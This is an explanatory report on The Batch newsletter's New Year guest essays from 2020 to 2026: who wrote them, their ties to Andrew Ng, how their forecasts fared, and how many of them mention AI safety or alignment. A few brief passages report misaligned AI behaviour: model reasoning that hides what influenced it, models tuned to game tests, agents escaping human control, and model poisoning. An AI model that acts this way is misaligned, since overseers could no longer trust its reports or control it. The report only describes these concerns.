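# The Batch's New Year issues: who writes the guest essays and how often they discuss AI safety

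## What are The Batch's New Year issues, and what do the essays hope for?

The Batch is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) from DeepLearning.AI, computer scientist Andrew Ng's online education company. Ng taught machine learning at Stanford University, led the Google Brain research team from its start in 2011 and co-founded the course platform Coursera. Issue 20 came out on 1 January 2020, according to the archive of The Batch (2020), so if the newsletter was weekly from the start, the first issue came out in August 2019. The company calls The Batch the AI newsletter "with the most subscribers in the world" on *Sign up for Data Points*, a page for a sister newsletter, but doesn't give a number.

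Around each New Year, The Batch's staff hand most of one issue to guests, who write about what they hope AI will achieve in the coming year. The seven issues for 2020 to 2026 contain 44 essays by 44 people, most of them researchers or executives. A blogger who sorted the essays by the human needs they address also counted 44 (*DeepLearning.AI "The Batch" - New Year Special Issues*, 2026).

### Format and dates

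Ng opens each issue with a letter, often on a subject of his own. For 2020 he wrote about his 101-year-old grandfather, and for 2022 about ways to set goals. A paragraph from the staff comes next, followed by the essays in alphabetical order by surname, each with a line about its author's job. The Batch's *Hopes for 2024 from Anastasis Germanidis, Sara Hooker, Percy Liang, Sasha Luccioni* quotes the question the staff asked, "What is your hope for the coming year?" Answers vary widely in length. Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University sent three bullet points for 2020, and Been Kim of Google Brain wrote ten paragraphs for 2023.

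| Issue | Date | Title of the essay section | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 January 2020 | High Hopes for 2020 | 9 |
| 72 | 30 December 2020 | Onward to 2021 | 5 |
| 125 | 29 December 2021 | Ring in the New | 7 |
| 177 | 28 December 2022 | Get Ready for 2023! | 5 |
| 229 | 27 December 2023 | Generating 2024 | 6 |
| 282 | 1 January 2025 | 2025 Beckons | 6 |
| 334 | 2 January 2026 | Agents of 2026 | 6 |

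The issue for 2027 had not appeared as of early December 2026. It would not have been due yet, since all seven earlier issues came out between 27 December and 2 January.

The New Year issue is the last of three annual specials. In late October the staff write a Halloween issue about fears of AI, and in December they write a winter holiday issue that reviews the year's main stories. The archive of The Batch lists the three for the winter of 2024 on 30 October, 25 December and 1 January. In The Batch's *Hopes for 2022 from Alexei Efros, Abeba Birhane, Yoav Shoham, Chip Huyen* (2021), the staff told readers that the Halloween and holiday issues had already covered the year's harms, such as bias and misinformation. Ng introduced The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) as part of an "annual tradition", and the staff's first article in it was about the fear that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks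 on their own, will escape human control. A permanent loss of control is one form of catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or the end of human control over AI.

### How the subjects moved

Learning methods, hardware and robots take up much of the first three issues. In The Batch's *Hopes for AI in 2020* (2020), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, pointed out that people learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward, takes millions of hours. LeCun proposed self-supervised learning, in which engineers hide part of the data, such as some frames of a video, and train the system to fill the gap. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia wanted more training in simulators, because real car accidents are too rare for a car to learn from. Chelsea Finn of Stanford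 wanted robots to learn from large stored datasets instead of gathering new data for each model. David Patterson, a computer architect at Berkeley, wrote about the new AI chips and advised buyers to ask for scores on MLPerf, a shared test of speed. Other guests that year wrote about social subjects. Dawn Song, for example, wanted people to control the data they generate.

Hardware came up again a year later in The Batch's *New Year Wishes From Fei-Fei Li, Harry Shum, Ayanna Howard, Ilya Sutskever* (2020), where Matthew Mattina of the chip designer Arm looked forward to medical neural networks on devices that use less power than an LED bulb. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford asked for $1 billion to $10 billion a year in public money for ten years to give American academics computing power and data. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, explained reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),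 a method that later became standard. The model produces varied outputs, people rate them, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. Sutskever presented it as a way to make models safer and more useful. That places it within AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by acting against human intentions. It also belongs to alignment, which means making a system's behaviour match what people intend or value.

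For 2022, the roboticist Wolfram Burgard wanted his colleagues to take robots out of the laboratory and let thousands of robots share what they learn. Abeba Birhane, who had audited large image datasets, wanted this kind of auditing to get money, staff and counselling for the people who do it. When she searched LAION-400M, a public collection of images and text from the web, for terms even remotely related to Black women, the results included pornographic images.

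The next issue, The Batch's *Hopes for 2023 from Yoshua Bengio, Been Kim, Douwe Kiela, Reza Zadeh* (2022), came out a few weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, doubted that larger models alone would close the gap with people and wanted systems that reason step by step over concepts and the relations between them. Zadeh hoped for active learning, in which a system generates examples it is uncertain about for a person to label. Kim wrote about interpretability, research into why a model produces the outputs it does, and criticized some of its tools for giving explanations for an untrained model that look just like those for a trained one.

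ChatGPT's success shaped the essays for 2024. Anastasis Germanidis, co-founder of the video company Runway, expected quick progress in generated video. Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere wanted models to serve more of the world's languages. Percy Liang of Stanford complained that developers had stopped disclosing how they build their models, and described an index his centre had made to score companies on openness. Sasha Luccioni returned to RLHF, focusing on the people who rank the outputs. She wrote that they include workers in Kenya and prisoners in Finland, some of them paid less than $2 an hour.

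In the New Year issue of The Batch (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, announced an "agentic era" in which AI would act for its users as well as talk to them, and Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley hoped for agents that work in the background. A year later, the staff put agents in the title of The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026 from David Cox, Adji Bousso Dieng* (2026), but only Tanmay Gupta of the Allen Institute for AI devoted a whole essay to them. He urged researchers to move from improving single predictions, such as drawing boxes around objects in photographs, to working on tasks that take many steps over hours or months. Cox, of IBM, argued for open models whose developers disclose the training data, and cited IBM's score of 95 percent on the Stanford transparency index. The other guests wrote about scientific discovery, biomedicine, schools and chatbots that bring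 people together.

LeCun for 2020, Bengio for 2023, Pelonomi Moiloa for 2024 and Albert Gu for 2025 all complained that machines need far more data than people do. Their wording was almost the same, though the rest of the field changed its vocabulary several times in those years. Moiloa, who runs the African AI company Lelapa AI, gave the example of her co-founder's three-year-old, who needed very little instruction to work out that "truck" names a class of vehicles. Gu, at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train a model with the much smaller amount a person needs.

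### Hopes and forecasts

The staff ask guests for their hopes, but many send something else. Patterson's essay is largely advice to buyers, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft told readers to prepare for exponential growth. Others made forecasts, which, unlike hopes, can prove false if they are worded precisely enough. Germanidis expected a "nontrivial percentage" of online video to make some use of generative models by the end of 2024, which almost any outcome would satisfy. Sutskever made a riskier forecast for 2021, that language models would become aware of the visual world. It proved correct. Twelve months later another guest, Yale Song, could name systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Facebook that had learned from images and text together.

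Three other essays make better tests, because they rest on claims about what AI can and cannot do.

Yoav Shoham, a Stanford emeritus professor and co-founder of the company AI21 Labs, wrote in his essay for 2022 that language models lacked reasoning. Models could then add one- and two-digit numbers, but they produced nonsense when asked for 1,123 plus 5,813. Shoham argued that people learn the principle of addition, while models are only shown examples, and that abstract reasoning does not "emerge from the statistics encoded in the weights" of a trained network. He concluded that engineers would have to add symbolic reasoning, meaning explicit rules that operate on symbols. He expected significant advances of this kind that year, and AI21 Labs later launched Jurassic-X, which The Batch described as a combination of neural networks and rule-based programs.

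Most of the progress came from elsewhere. By the end of 2022, large models could work through problems in explicit steps when given a few worked examples, or just the prompt "Let's think step by step", according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The survey left open whether this was real reasoning. The winter holiday issue of The Batch (2025) explains that developers then trained models to reason without a prompt, by giving them problems with checkable answers in mathematics, science and programming and rewarding correct results. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early product of this training, beat its predecessor GPT-4o by 43 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems and by 22 points on PhD-level science questions.

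Shoham was right about the models of his time, but he was wrong about the remedy, because the ability appeared in the weights of a neural network, where he said it would not. A defender could answer that rewards for correct answers are more than the statistics of text, and that symbolic tools do help. OpenAI's o4-mini gained just over 3 points on a hard test spanning 100 fields when it could use tools, but that is small compared with the gain from training. Shoham also promised that reasoning models would be able to explain their answers. The evidence for this is weaker, since Anthropic found that a model's written steps can leave out information that influenced its conclusion, such as a hint in the prompt.

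Gonzalez predicted in one sentence that progress in training foundation models, the large general models that developers build products on, would slow in 2025 as the field hit "scaling limits" and the cost of running the models kept rising. The Batch had run the headline "Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains" in November 2024, and Gu wrote in the same New Year issue as Gonzalez that more people who train models were coming to believe in diminishing returns.

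The slowdown did not come. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, a period that includes all of 2025. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high and ahead of the earlier trend. Costs fell, also contrary to the forecast. Epoch AI calculated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test dropped from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent in under 18 months.

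Gonzalez's forecast holds up better if he meant only that ever larger training runs on ever more text would bring smaller gains. The winter holiday issue of The Batch gives that reading some support, since its writers credit much of 2025's improvement to reinforcement learning and to agent software built around the models. Reasoning also takes a lot of computation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 160 million tokens on one set of benchmarks with reasoning on and 7.4 million with it off. Still, reinforcement learning is a way of training foundation models, and Gonzalez made no exception for it. His hope fared much better than his forecast. He had wanted an "explosion of innovation" on top of the models, especially in agents, and by the end of 2025 coding agents could manage long jobs by dividing them among several sub-agents.

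Adji Bousso Dieng, who leads a research laboratory at Princeton University, hoped that in 2026 AI would turn from a tool for efficiency into "a catalyst for scientific discovery". She argued that training rewards a model for matching its data, so the model becomes good at what is common there and poor at what is rare. Her group found that even AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, struggles with rare ones. Discovery is a search for rare things, so she wanted researchers to make diversity itself a mathematical objective. Her laboratory's Vendi Score measures diversity as, roughly, the number of effectively different items in a collection. By optimising this score, the group found stable, energy-efficient metal-organic frameworks that standard searches had missed. Metal-organic frameworks are porous materials, some of which can capture carbon dioxide.

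Progress in mathematics in 2026 went further than Dieng had asked. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from that month. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026) lists a "Navier-Stokes Controversy" in its headlines, which is a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months,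 more than between 1992 and 2025.

Dieng's hope came true in mathematics, apparently without the change of method she thought it needed, since none of the published accounts credits a diversity objective. Her own examples came from materials and proteins, which are harder to search than mathematics. A computer can check a proposed proof line by line, however strange it looks, but someone has to make a new material in a laboratory to find out whether it works.

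## Who has written the essays, and how are they connected?

The table lists the 44 guests by the year their issue looked ahead to, along with the jobs given in the line below each essay. Several have since changed jobs. Sutskever, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

| Issue for | Guest | Role at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Anima Anandkumar | Director of machine learning research, Nvidia; professor, Caltech |
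| 2020 | Oren Etzioni | Chief executive, Allen Institute for AI; professor, University of Washington; partner, Madrona Venture Group |
| 2020 | Chelsea Finn | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| 2020 | Yann LeCun | Vice president and chief AI scientist, Facebook; professor, New York University |
| 2020 | Kai-Fu Lee | Chairman and chief executive, Sinovation Ventures |
| 2020 | David Patterson | Professor, UC Berkeley |
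| 2020 | Richard Socher | Chief scientist, Salesforce |
| 2020 | Dawn Song | Chief executive and co-founder, Oasis Labs; professor, UC Berkeley |
| 2020 | Zhi-Hua Zhou | Professor, Nanjing University |
| 2021 | Ayanna Howard | Chair of Interactive Computing, Georgia Institute of Technology |
| 2021 | Fei-Fei Li | Professor and co-director of the Institute for Human-Centered AI, Stanford |
| 2021 | Matthew Mattina | Head of the machine learning research lab, Arm |
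| 2021 | Harry Shum | Chairman, xiaoice.ai; adjunct professor, Tsinghua University |
| 2021 | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI |
| 2022 | Abeba Birhane | PhD researcher, University College Dublin |
| 2022 | Wolfram Burgard | Professor, University of Freiburg |
| 2022 | Alexei Efros | Professor, UC Berkeley |
| 2022 | Chip Huyen | Working on a start-up; teacher of a course at Stanford |
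| 2022 | Yoav Shoham | Co-founder, AI21 Labs; professor emeritus, Stanford |
| 2022 | Yale Song | Researcher, Microsoft Research |
| 2022 | Matt Zeiler | Founder and chief executive, Clarifai |
| 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila |
| 2023 | Alon Halevy | Director, Reality Labs Research, Meta |
| 2023 | Douwe Kiela | Adjunct professor, Stanford |
| 2023 | Been Kim | Research scientist, Google Brain |
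| 2023 | Reza Zadeh | Founder and chief executive, Matroid; adjunct professor, Stanford |
| 2024 | Anastasis Germanidis | Co-founder and chief technology officer, Runway |
| 2024 | Sara Hooker | Senior vice president of research, Cohere |
| 2024 | Percy Liang | Associate professor, Stanford; co-founder, Together AI |
| 2024 | Sasha Luccioni | Research scientist and climate lead, Hugging Face |
| 2024 | Pelonomi Moiloa | Chief executive, Lelapa AI |
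| 2024 | Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer, Microsoft |
| 2025 | Hanno Basse | Chief technology officer, Stability AI |
| 2025 | David Ding | Co-founder, Udio |
| 2025 | Joseph Gonzalez | Professor, UC Berkeley; co-founder, RunLLM; adviser to Genmo and Letta |
| 2025 | Albert Gu | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University; chief scientist, Cartesia AI |
| 2025 | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Microsoft AI |
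| 2025 | Audrey Tang | Cyber Ambassador of Taiwan |
| 2026 | David Cox | Vice president for AI models, IBM Research |
| 2026 | Adji Bousso Dieng | Founder of the Vertaix research lab, Princeton University |
| 2026 | Juan M. Lavista Ferres | Chief data scientist, Microsoft; director of its AI for Good Lab |
| 2026 | Tanmay Gupta | Senior research scientist, Allen Institute for AI |
| 2026 | Pengtao Xie | Associate professor, UC San Diego; adjunct, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI |
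| 2026 | Sharon Zhou | Corporate vice president of AI, AMD |

### Where the guests worked

Many guests held more than one position. The counts below follow the bylines, and a guest with two current positions counts once at each organisation. Former positions do not count, so Sharon Zhou, who had taught at Stanford but had left by the time she wrote, is not counted under Stanford.

Stanford had the most guests, with seven: Finn, Li, Huyen, Shoham, Kiela, Zadeh and Liang. Only Finn, Li and Liang were full members of the faculty. Shoham had retired, Kiela and Zadeh were adjuncts, and Huyen taught one course. UC Berkeley had four (Patterson, Dawn Song, Efros and Gonzalez), and so did Microsoft (Yale Song, Scott, Suleyman and Lavista Ferres). The Allen Institute for AI had two (Etzioni and Gupta), as did Facebook, later Meta (LeCun and Halevy).

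Few guests worked at the companies that build the most powerful models, other than Microsoft and Meta. Sutskever was the only guest from OpenAI. Been Kim was the only one with Google in her byline. Patterson's byline listed only his Berkeley post, but he had also been an engineer at Google since 2016. Nobody came from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and Ding had worked there. No guest worked for an organisation devoted to AI safety.

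Just over half the guests, 23, had a university post, if Birhane's place as a doctoral researcher counts as one. Eleven of the 23 also had a job at a company or a venture capital firm. Liang, for example, ran the Stanford centre that produces the transparency index and had co-founded Together AI, a company in the industry the index scores.

Thirteen guests were founders or executives of start-ups. Ten had founded their companies (Dawn Song, Shoham, Zeiler, Zadeh, Germanidis, Liang, Moiloa, Ding, Gonzalez and Gu), and three were executives (Shum, Hooker and Basse). Sutskever would be a fourteenth if OpenAI still counted as a start-up in 2020, and Huyen could be a fifteenth. Start-up founders and executives wrote eight of the 12 essays for 2024 and 2025, when investors were putting a lot of money into generative AI, but none for 2026.

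Seven guests worked outside North America: Lee, Shum and Zhi-Hua Zhou in China, Birhane in Ireland, Burgard in Germany, Moiloa in South Africa and Tang in Taiwan. No issue had more than two of them, and the issues for 2023 and 2026 had none. Counting guests by their employer's headquarters would add a few others, such as Mattina, who worked for Arm, a British company.

### Ties to Ng and DeepLearning.AI

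At least 13 of the 44 writers have a documented tie to Ng or his company. They studied or worked with him, wrote a paper with him, or took part in DeepLearning.AI's courses, interviews or events.

Of the essayists, Sharon Zhou has the closest connection to Ng. She was his doctoral student at Stanford and taught DeepLearning.AI's course on generative adversarial networks, according to an interview with her in Coursera's *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) Specialization from DeepLearning.AI*. Ng later invested in Lamini, the company Zhou founded. SiliconANGLE's *Lamini raises $25M for its AI development and inference platform* (2024) lists him among the investors, along with the venture capital arm of the chipmaker AMD. Zhou had moved to AMD by the time she wrote her essay for 2026.

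Two other guests trained with Ng. Socher did his doctoral work on deep learning with Ng and the linguist Chris Manning, according to the biography in Socher (2016), *Deep Learning for Sentiment Analysis*. Sutskever was a postdoctoral researcher with Ng for about two months in 2012.

Ng calls Li "my old friend" in *Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li on Human-Centered AI*, an interview for his students. The two began talking in 2007, and Ng remembers how stressful it was when he, Manning and others tried to recruit her to Stanford. He had also used Caltech 101, an image collection she built as a student, in his papers. Stanford HAI's *Health Care's AI Future* (2021) reports that they appeared together in 2021 at a health care event organised by DeepLearning.AI and Li's institute.

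Seven more guests appeared in the company's interviews or on its panel. Ng interviewed Bengio in 2017 and LeCun and Dawn Song in 2018 for "Heroes of Deep Learning", a series listed on the page *AI Heroes*. He interviewed Etzioni for *Heroes of NLP*, a similar series on natural language processing, and Finn in *Andrew Ng and Chelsea Finn on AI and Robotics*. Anandkumar and Efros joined Ng, Zhou and Ian Goodfellow, the inventor of GANs, on a panel called "GANs for Good", which marked the launch of Zhou's course. The panel features in The Batch's *GAN Special Issue! Ian Goodfellow For Real, Detecting Fakes, Including Minorities*, which its archive dates to 30 September 2020.

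The last two ties are much weaker. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019) has 22 authors, including Luccioni, Ng and Bengio. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022), a paper on benchmarks for improving training data instead of models, has 47 authors, including Kiela and Ng, and two people on a list that long may never have spoken. The full list appears in the references of *NeurIPS 2024 Ariel Data Challenge* (2025).

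The count of 13 is a minimum, because friendships and shared committees often leave no public trace, and DeepLearning.AI makes courses with AI companies that may employ other guests. Such a course would be weak evidence of a connection unless the guest helped to make it. The count leaves out Huyen, Shoham, Zadeh and Liang, whose only known link to Ng is that they taught at the same university. Including them would bring it to 17.

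Some of the ties began too late to explain why the writer was invited. Anandkumar wrote her essay almost nine months before the GAN panel. Finn's interview is part of a course that Ng rebuilt in 2022, more than two years after her essay, though she and Ng were both already at Stanford when she wrote it. The page for Etzioni's interview has no date. The other ten writers' ties began before they wrote their essays.

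Ties are also more common among the early guests. Eight of the 14 in the first two issues have one, compared with five of the 30 since. Counting only ties known to predate the essay, the figures are five of 14 and five of 30, a smaller drop. The newsletter's founder may well have started with acquaintances and looked further afield once the newsletter had a reputation. But the drop may partly reflect which records are easy to find, because the interview series date from the company's early years, and any ties formed through its newer courses would mostly involve later guests.

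Guests also have connections to one another besides Ng. Bengio and Luccioni were both at Mila, a Montreal research institute, when they worked on the climate paper. Liang was a senior fellow at the Stanford institute that Li co-directed. Zhou told Coursera that she had worked with Bengio's team on a GAN that turned street photographs into pictures of future floods, and that her first GAN project was with a student of Anandkumar's. In the same interview she named Dieng as someone who inspired her, and years later the two wrote for the same New Year issue.

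### Did personal ties decide who was invited?

The staff say little about how they choose guest essayists. In the issue for 2024, The Batch wrote that "we asked some of AI's brightest minds", and a year later it said it had asked "leaders of the field". None of the seven issues explains who chose the writers or whether Ng had a say.

The table contains only people who accepted and whose essays the staff published. It would look the same if the editors had invited people from Anthropic and they had all declined. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its staff could have written for only five issues, which contain 30 essays in total. With so few essays, a company can be absent by chance. Google DeepMind is also absent, though it is older and larger than Anthropic.

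Most of Ng's best-known former students have not contributed essays, which suggests that closeness to him does not decide who writes them. Goodfellow, the roboticist Pieter Abbeel and Quoc Le of Google Brain have never written for a New Year issue, although all three took part in DeepLearning.AI's interview series. The two series feature 12 people on their pages, and only LeCun, Bengio, Dawn Song and Etzioni have contributed essays. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, has not. Some of the other eight may have declined an invitation, which the table does not record.

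Four out of 12 is still a high rate compared with AI researchers in general, but Ng picked famous people to interview, which would produce the same result. An editor who had never met Ng could easily have chosen LeCun, Bengio, Li and Sutskever, and so included four of the 13 ties by accident. Ng's career has also brought him into contact with a large share of the field's prominent people, and the field is small at the top. Hooker wrote in The Batch that so few people were responsible for recent breakthroughs that she knew many of them personally.

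Whether 13 is a lot can't be judged without a comparison group. One could take 44 equally prominent researchers who have not written for The Batch and look for ties to Ng in the same way. If about 13 of them had one, the number of ties among the guest writers would need no special explanation.

A quarter of the guests had posts at Stanford or Berkeley, and The Batch gives DeepLearning.AI's address as Page Mill Road in Palo Alto, close to Stanford. Guests send in a text and do not have to travel, so living nearby helps mainly because Ng or the staff are more likely to know them. Location is therefore one of the ways the network forms rather than a separate cause.

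Readers' interests explain some choices that fame does not. Many readers build software, and Ng's letters urge them to build more. Huyen explained in The Batch how companies could move from making predictions in daily batches to making them while a customer is still on the website, and named the streaming tools they would need. Gupta, who worked on agents, and Ding, who worked on music generation, were not celebrities either, but developers were keen to try both technologies. A wish to promote Ng's businesses explains much less. No guest's byline mentions DeepLearning.AI or his other ventures, AI Fund and Landing AI, and Zhou is the only guest known to have had him as an investor.

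The network explanation fits Birhane, Moiloa and Tang worst. None of them has a known tie to Ng, and none worked at a famous laboratory or lived in California. Birhane, then a doctoral student, used her essay to accuse AI researchers of overselling their models and to praise critics such as Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, whose work she thought the field undervalued. Moiloa argued that mainstream AI neglects people in places short of data, electricity and computers. Tang, a former minister of digital affairs and the only guest who held a government post, wrote about Polis, a tool that maps opinions to find points on which divided groups agree.

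The staff seem to have searched for people like these, since they would not have found all three through either Ng's circle or a ranking of well-known researchers. Their search included critics of the industry, an African entrepreneur and a politician. Personal ties probably made an invitation more likely, especially in the first two issues, but they were clearly not required.

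## How often do the essays mention safety or alignment?

Seven of the 44 essays, about one in six, explicitly mention safety or alignment. An essay counts if at least one sentence refers explicitly to the safety of AI systems in general, or to their alignment with human values or judgments. The count is based on a reading of the essays for this report, and another reader might classify some of them differently. It excludes Ng's letters and the staff's introductions.

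| Issue for | Essays | Explicit mentions | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 0 | |
| 2021 | 5 | 2 | Li, Sutskever |
| 2022 | 7 | 0 | |
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | Kiela |
| 2024 | 6 | 1 | Liang |
| 2025 | 6 | 3 | Basse, Suleyman, Tang |
| 2026 | 6 | 0 | |
| Total | 44 | 7 | |

The numbers are too small to show a trend. Half the guests mentioned safety or alignment in the issue for 2025 and none did in the issue for 2026, but in an issue of six essays, one guest changes the share by 17 percentage points.

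Searching for "safe" and "align", including inside longer words, finds five essays besides the seven counted here. Two of them, by LeCun and Anandkumar, are about driving safely. Anandkumar's comes closest to AI safety, but it is about one kind of machine. In *Hopes for 2022*, Yale Song listed misalignment between sound and picture among the technical problems of video. In *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*, Gupta wanted to align research with useful tasks, and Xie wanted models to represent different kinds of medical data in matching ways.

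No essay discusses catastrophic risk. Gonzalez mentions superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but only to leave the debate about it "to the philosophers".

### How much the seven essays say

Sutskever, Kiela, Liang and Tang give the subject some room. The other three mention it in passing.

In The Batch's *New Year Wishes*, Sutskever promised that OpenAI would make its models safer as it made them smarter. He was concerned about unreliability. GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, learned indiscriminately from its training text and could pick up unwanted behaviour, so people had to check and edit what it wrote. He proposed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a remedy and reported that models learned quickly from a fairly modest number of human ratings. He thought safety also made models more useful, because more people can use a model they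 trust. He didn't discuss what happens when safety and usefulness conflict, or when the human raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Kiela was warier two years later. His essay in The Batch's *Hopes for 2023*, "Less Hype, More Caution", said that models were too easy to misuse, stated falsehoods confidently, and could not credit their sources. There were also signs that larger models might be more biased. He hoped that work on "alignment, attribution, and uncertainty" would lead to safer systems. Attribution means tracing a statement to its source, and work on uncertainty helps a model recognise when it may be wrong. Kiela also wanted more accurate reward models, which score outputs in place of human judges during RLHF, so he evidently thought Sutskever's method needed more work. He also described an "evaluation crisis", in which researchers lacked good ways to measure how models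 perform in real use.

Sutskever had written about guiding a model's behaviour "in ways we want", without saying who "we" were. Liang raised that question in The Batch's *Hopes for 2024*. Developers say that their models align with human values, he wrote, "but whose values are we talking about?" He expected assistants like ChatGPT to become the main way people find information and make decisions, so any bias in them would have wide effects. He wanted a more democratic process for choosing the values, and thought its legitimacy was what mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to fund or carry out research on such processes, and he hoped some of it would reach their products.

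Liang gave safety and alignment more space than any other guest. He called for safety evaluations and said that his centre at Stanford was working on an industry standard for them with MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. He acknowledged that no test can cover all the uses of a general-purpose model, which are almost unlimited, and that developers may tune their models to do well on existing tests. He added that someone must also explain the results to the public.

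Tang's essay for 2025 partly answers Liang's question about values by proposing pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI with the values of many groups instead of one. Tang argued that outsiders can see an institution's blind spots, and wanted the public to have a say at every stage, from building datasets to setting the rules for governing AI. Most of the essay applies this idea to social media. Platforms now rank posts by the attention they attract. Tang wanted them to favour posts that help divided groups understand each other, and to label the communities a post concerns and the division it is meant to mend. This approach works best where some agreement already exists, and Tang did not explain which values a model should follow when there is none.

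The other three mentions are brief. Li's essay on research funding mentions safety in its second-to-last sentence, as one of several challenges she thought a stronger public research system would help to meet. Basse, of the image-generation company Stability AI, used one of his three bullet points to ask developers to build safety into products from the start. In another, he called small models tuned for a single task "the safest and most responsible way" to deploy generative AI. This is plausible, since a narrow model has fewer ways to go wrong, but he gave no evidence for it. Suleyman wrote that AI agents "demand the highest standards of safety, security, and responsibility". He did not say what the standards should be, and his next sentence was about the difficulty of connecting agents to other systems.

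That leaves four essays out of 44, or one in eleven, that do more than mention the subject.

### Essays on present harms and on the scrutiny of models

Five more guests wrote mainly about harm AI was already causing, or about how to examine models and the data behind them. A broad definition of AI safety would include all their essays, but none mentions AI safety in general or alignment.

Dawn Song wrote about privacy in The Batch. She said companies were sharing and selling people's locations, prescriptions and gene sequences, and those people had almost no control over it. Part of her solution was to use secure hardware and cryptography, which can let a company compute with data it can't read, and a shared ledger, which can record each use so that others can audit it. She also wanted more work on federated learning, in which a model trains on data that stays with its owners. Her company,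 Oasis Labs, was building parts of this system, so she had a commercial interest in what she hoped for.

Howard thought the problem began with engineers' training. Civil engineers design a bridge for a specific river and the traffic that will cross it, she wrote in The Batch, but AI engineers build a face-matching program, hand it over and move on, unaware that the police are using it to compare mugshots with pencil sketches. She wanted courses to use such real cases, and employers to require continuing education in ethics, as doctors and nurses must keep studying to practise. She expected a few leading companies could shift the field because their competitors would follow.

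Birhane's essay on web datasets dealt with the stage before training. She wrote that data from the web is "like a toxic waste" unless people audit and curate it, and that models trained on it will reproduce the cruelty and bigotry it contains. She had already found racist and misogynistic labels in two widely used datasets, TinyImages and ImageNet, before she searched LAION-400M. She hoped such audits would become a normal part of AI research.

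Kim was more concerned with understanding than with harm. Tools meant to explain a model's output had several faults besides the one with untrained models. A tiny change to an image could alter the explanation without changing the model's answer, and good explanations did not necessarily help people use the model better. Kim proposed in The Batch that researchers study models the way other scientists study people and animals, by observing them, running controlled experiments and looking inside. A team at the University of Tübingen had found that image models rely more on texture than on shape, so an explanation that highlights an elephant's outline can mislead, because the model may be responding to the skin. Safety researchers could use such findings, but Kim's stated aim was better communication between people and machines.

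Luccioni's essay comes closest to mentioning safety or alignment explicitly. She explained that RLHF makes models better at following instructions and less likely to produce toxic text, which describes alignment without naming it. But her concern was the poorly paid workers who rank the models' outputs, whom Sutskever had mentioned only as "a broad set of human judges". She also objected that developers had trained on books, drawings and photographs without consent. She wanted developers to ask creators first instead of making them opt out, and praised ai.txt, a file that website owners can use to restrict commercial AI training on their content.

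### Borderline cases

Zhi-Hua Zhou is the strongest candidate for an eighth, although he didn't use the word "safety". One of his three bullet points for 2020 asked for more discussion of how to prevent "wrong developments or misuses of AI techniques". Preventing misuse is part of AI safety, and Zhou gave it a larger share of his short text than Li or Suleyman gave to safety in theirs.

Cox's essay is the hardest to classify. He ended it by hoping for AI that is "maybe a little more cautious in 2026", but by caution he meant the stability that IBM offers its customers. He also warned that someone could poison a model by training it on compromised data, and wrote that AI should not represent the values of only one company. That last remark is close to Liang's question about values, and counting it would give the 2026 issue one mention. This count excludes it because Cox is arguing about who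 owns and controls AI and does not discuss how to make a model follow anyone's values.

Xie wanted medical models to account for their own uncertainty and show their evidence, for example by linking a gene to the part of an image that supports the same conclusion. Both abilities would help doctors catch errors before a patient suffers, but he was writing about medicine, not AI in general.

The table shows how the total grows as the rule loosens.

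| What counts | Essays added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Naming AI safety in general, or alignment | | 7 |
| Also asking for less misuse, more caution or medical models that doctors can check | Zhi-Hua Zhou, Cox, Xie | 10 |
| Also writing mainly about present harms or the scrutiny of models | Dawn Song, Howard, Birhane, Kim, Luccioni | 15 |
| Also touching on danger, reliability, regulation or deception | Anandkumar, Burgard, Shoham, Zeiler, Bengio, Moiloa, Gu, Sharon Zhou | 23 |

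The 15 essays, about a third of the total, include at least one from every issue. The last row counts very slight mentions. Moiloa hoped in half a sentence that regulation would improve, and Sharon Zhou contrasted the friendly chatbot she wanted with "a deceptive agent". By that standard, Halevy, who discussed privacy, and Lavista Ferres, who worried that software for detecting AI-written essays would harm honest students, could also count. The strict rule leaves out some relevant essays, but it is much easier for another reader to check.

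### What happened to Liang's hope for transparency

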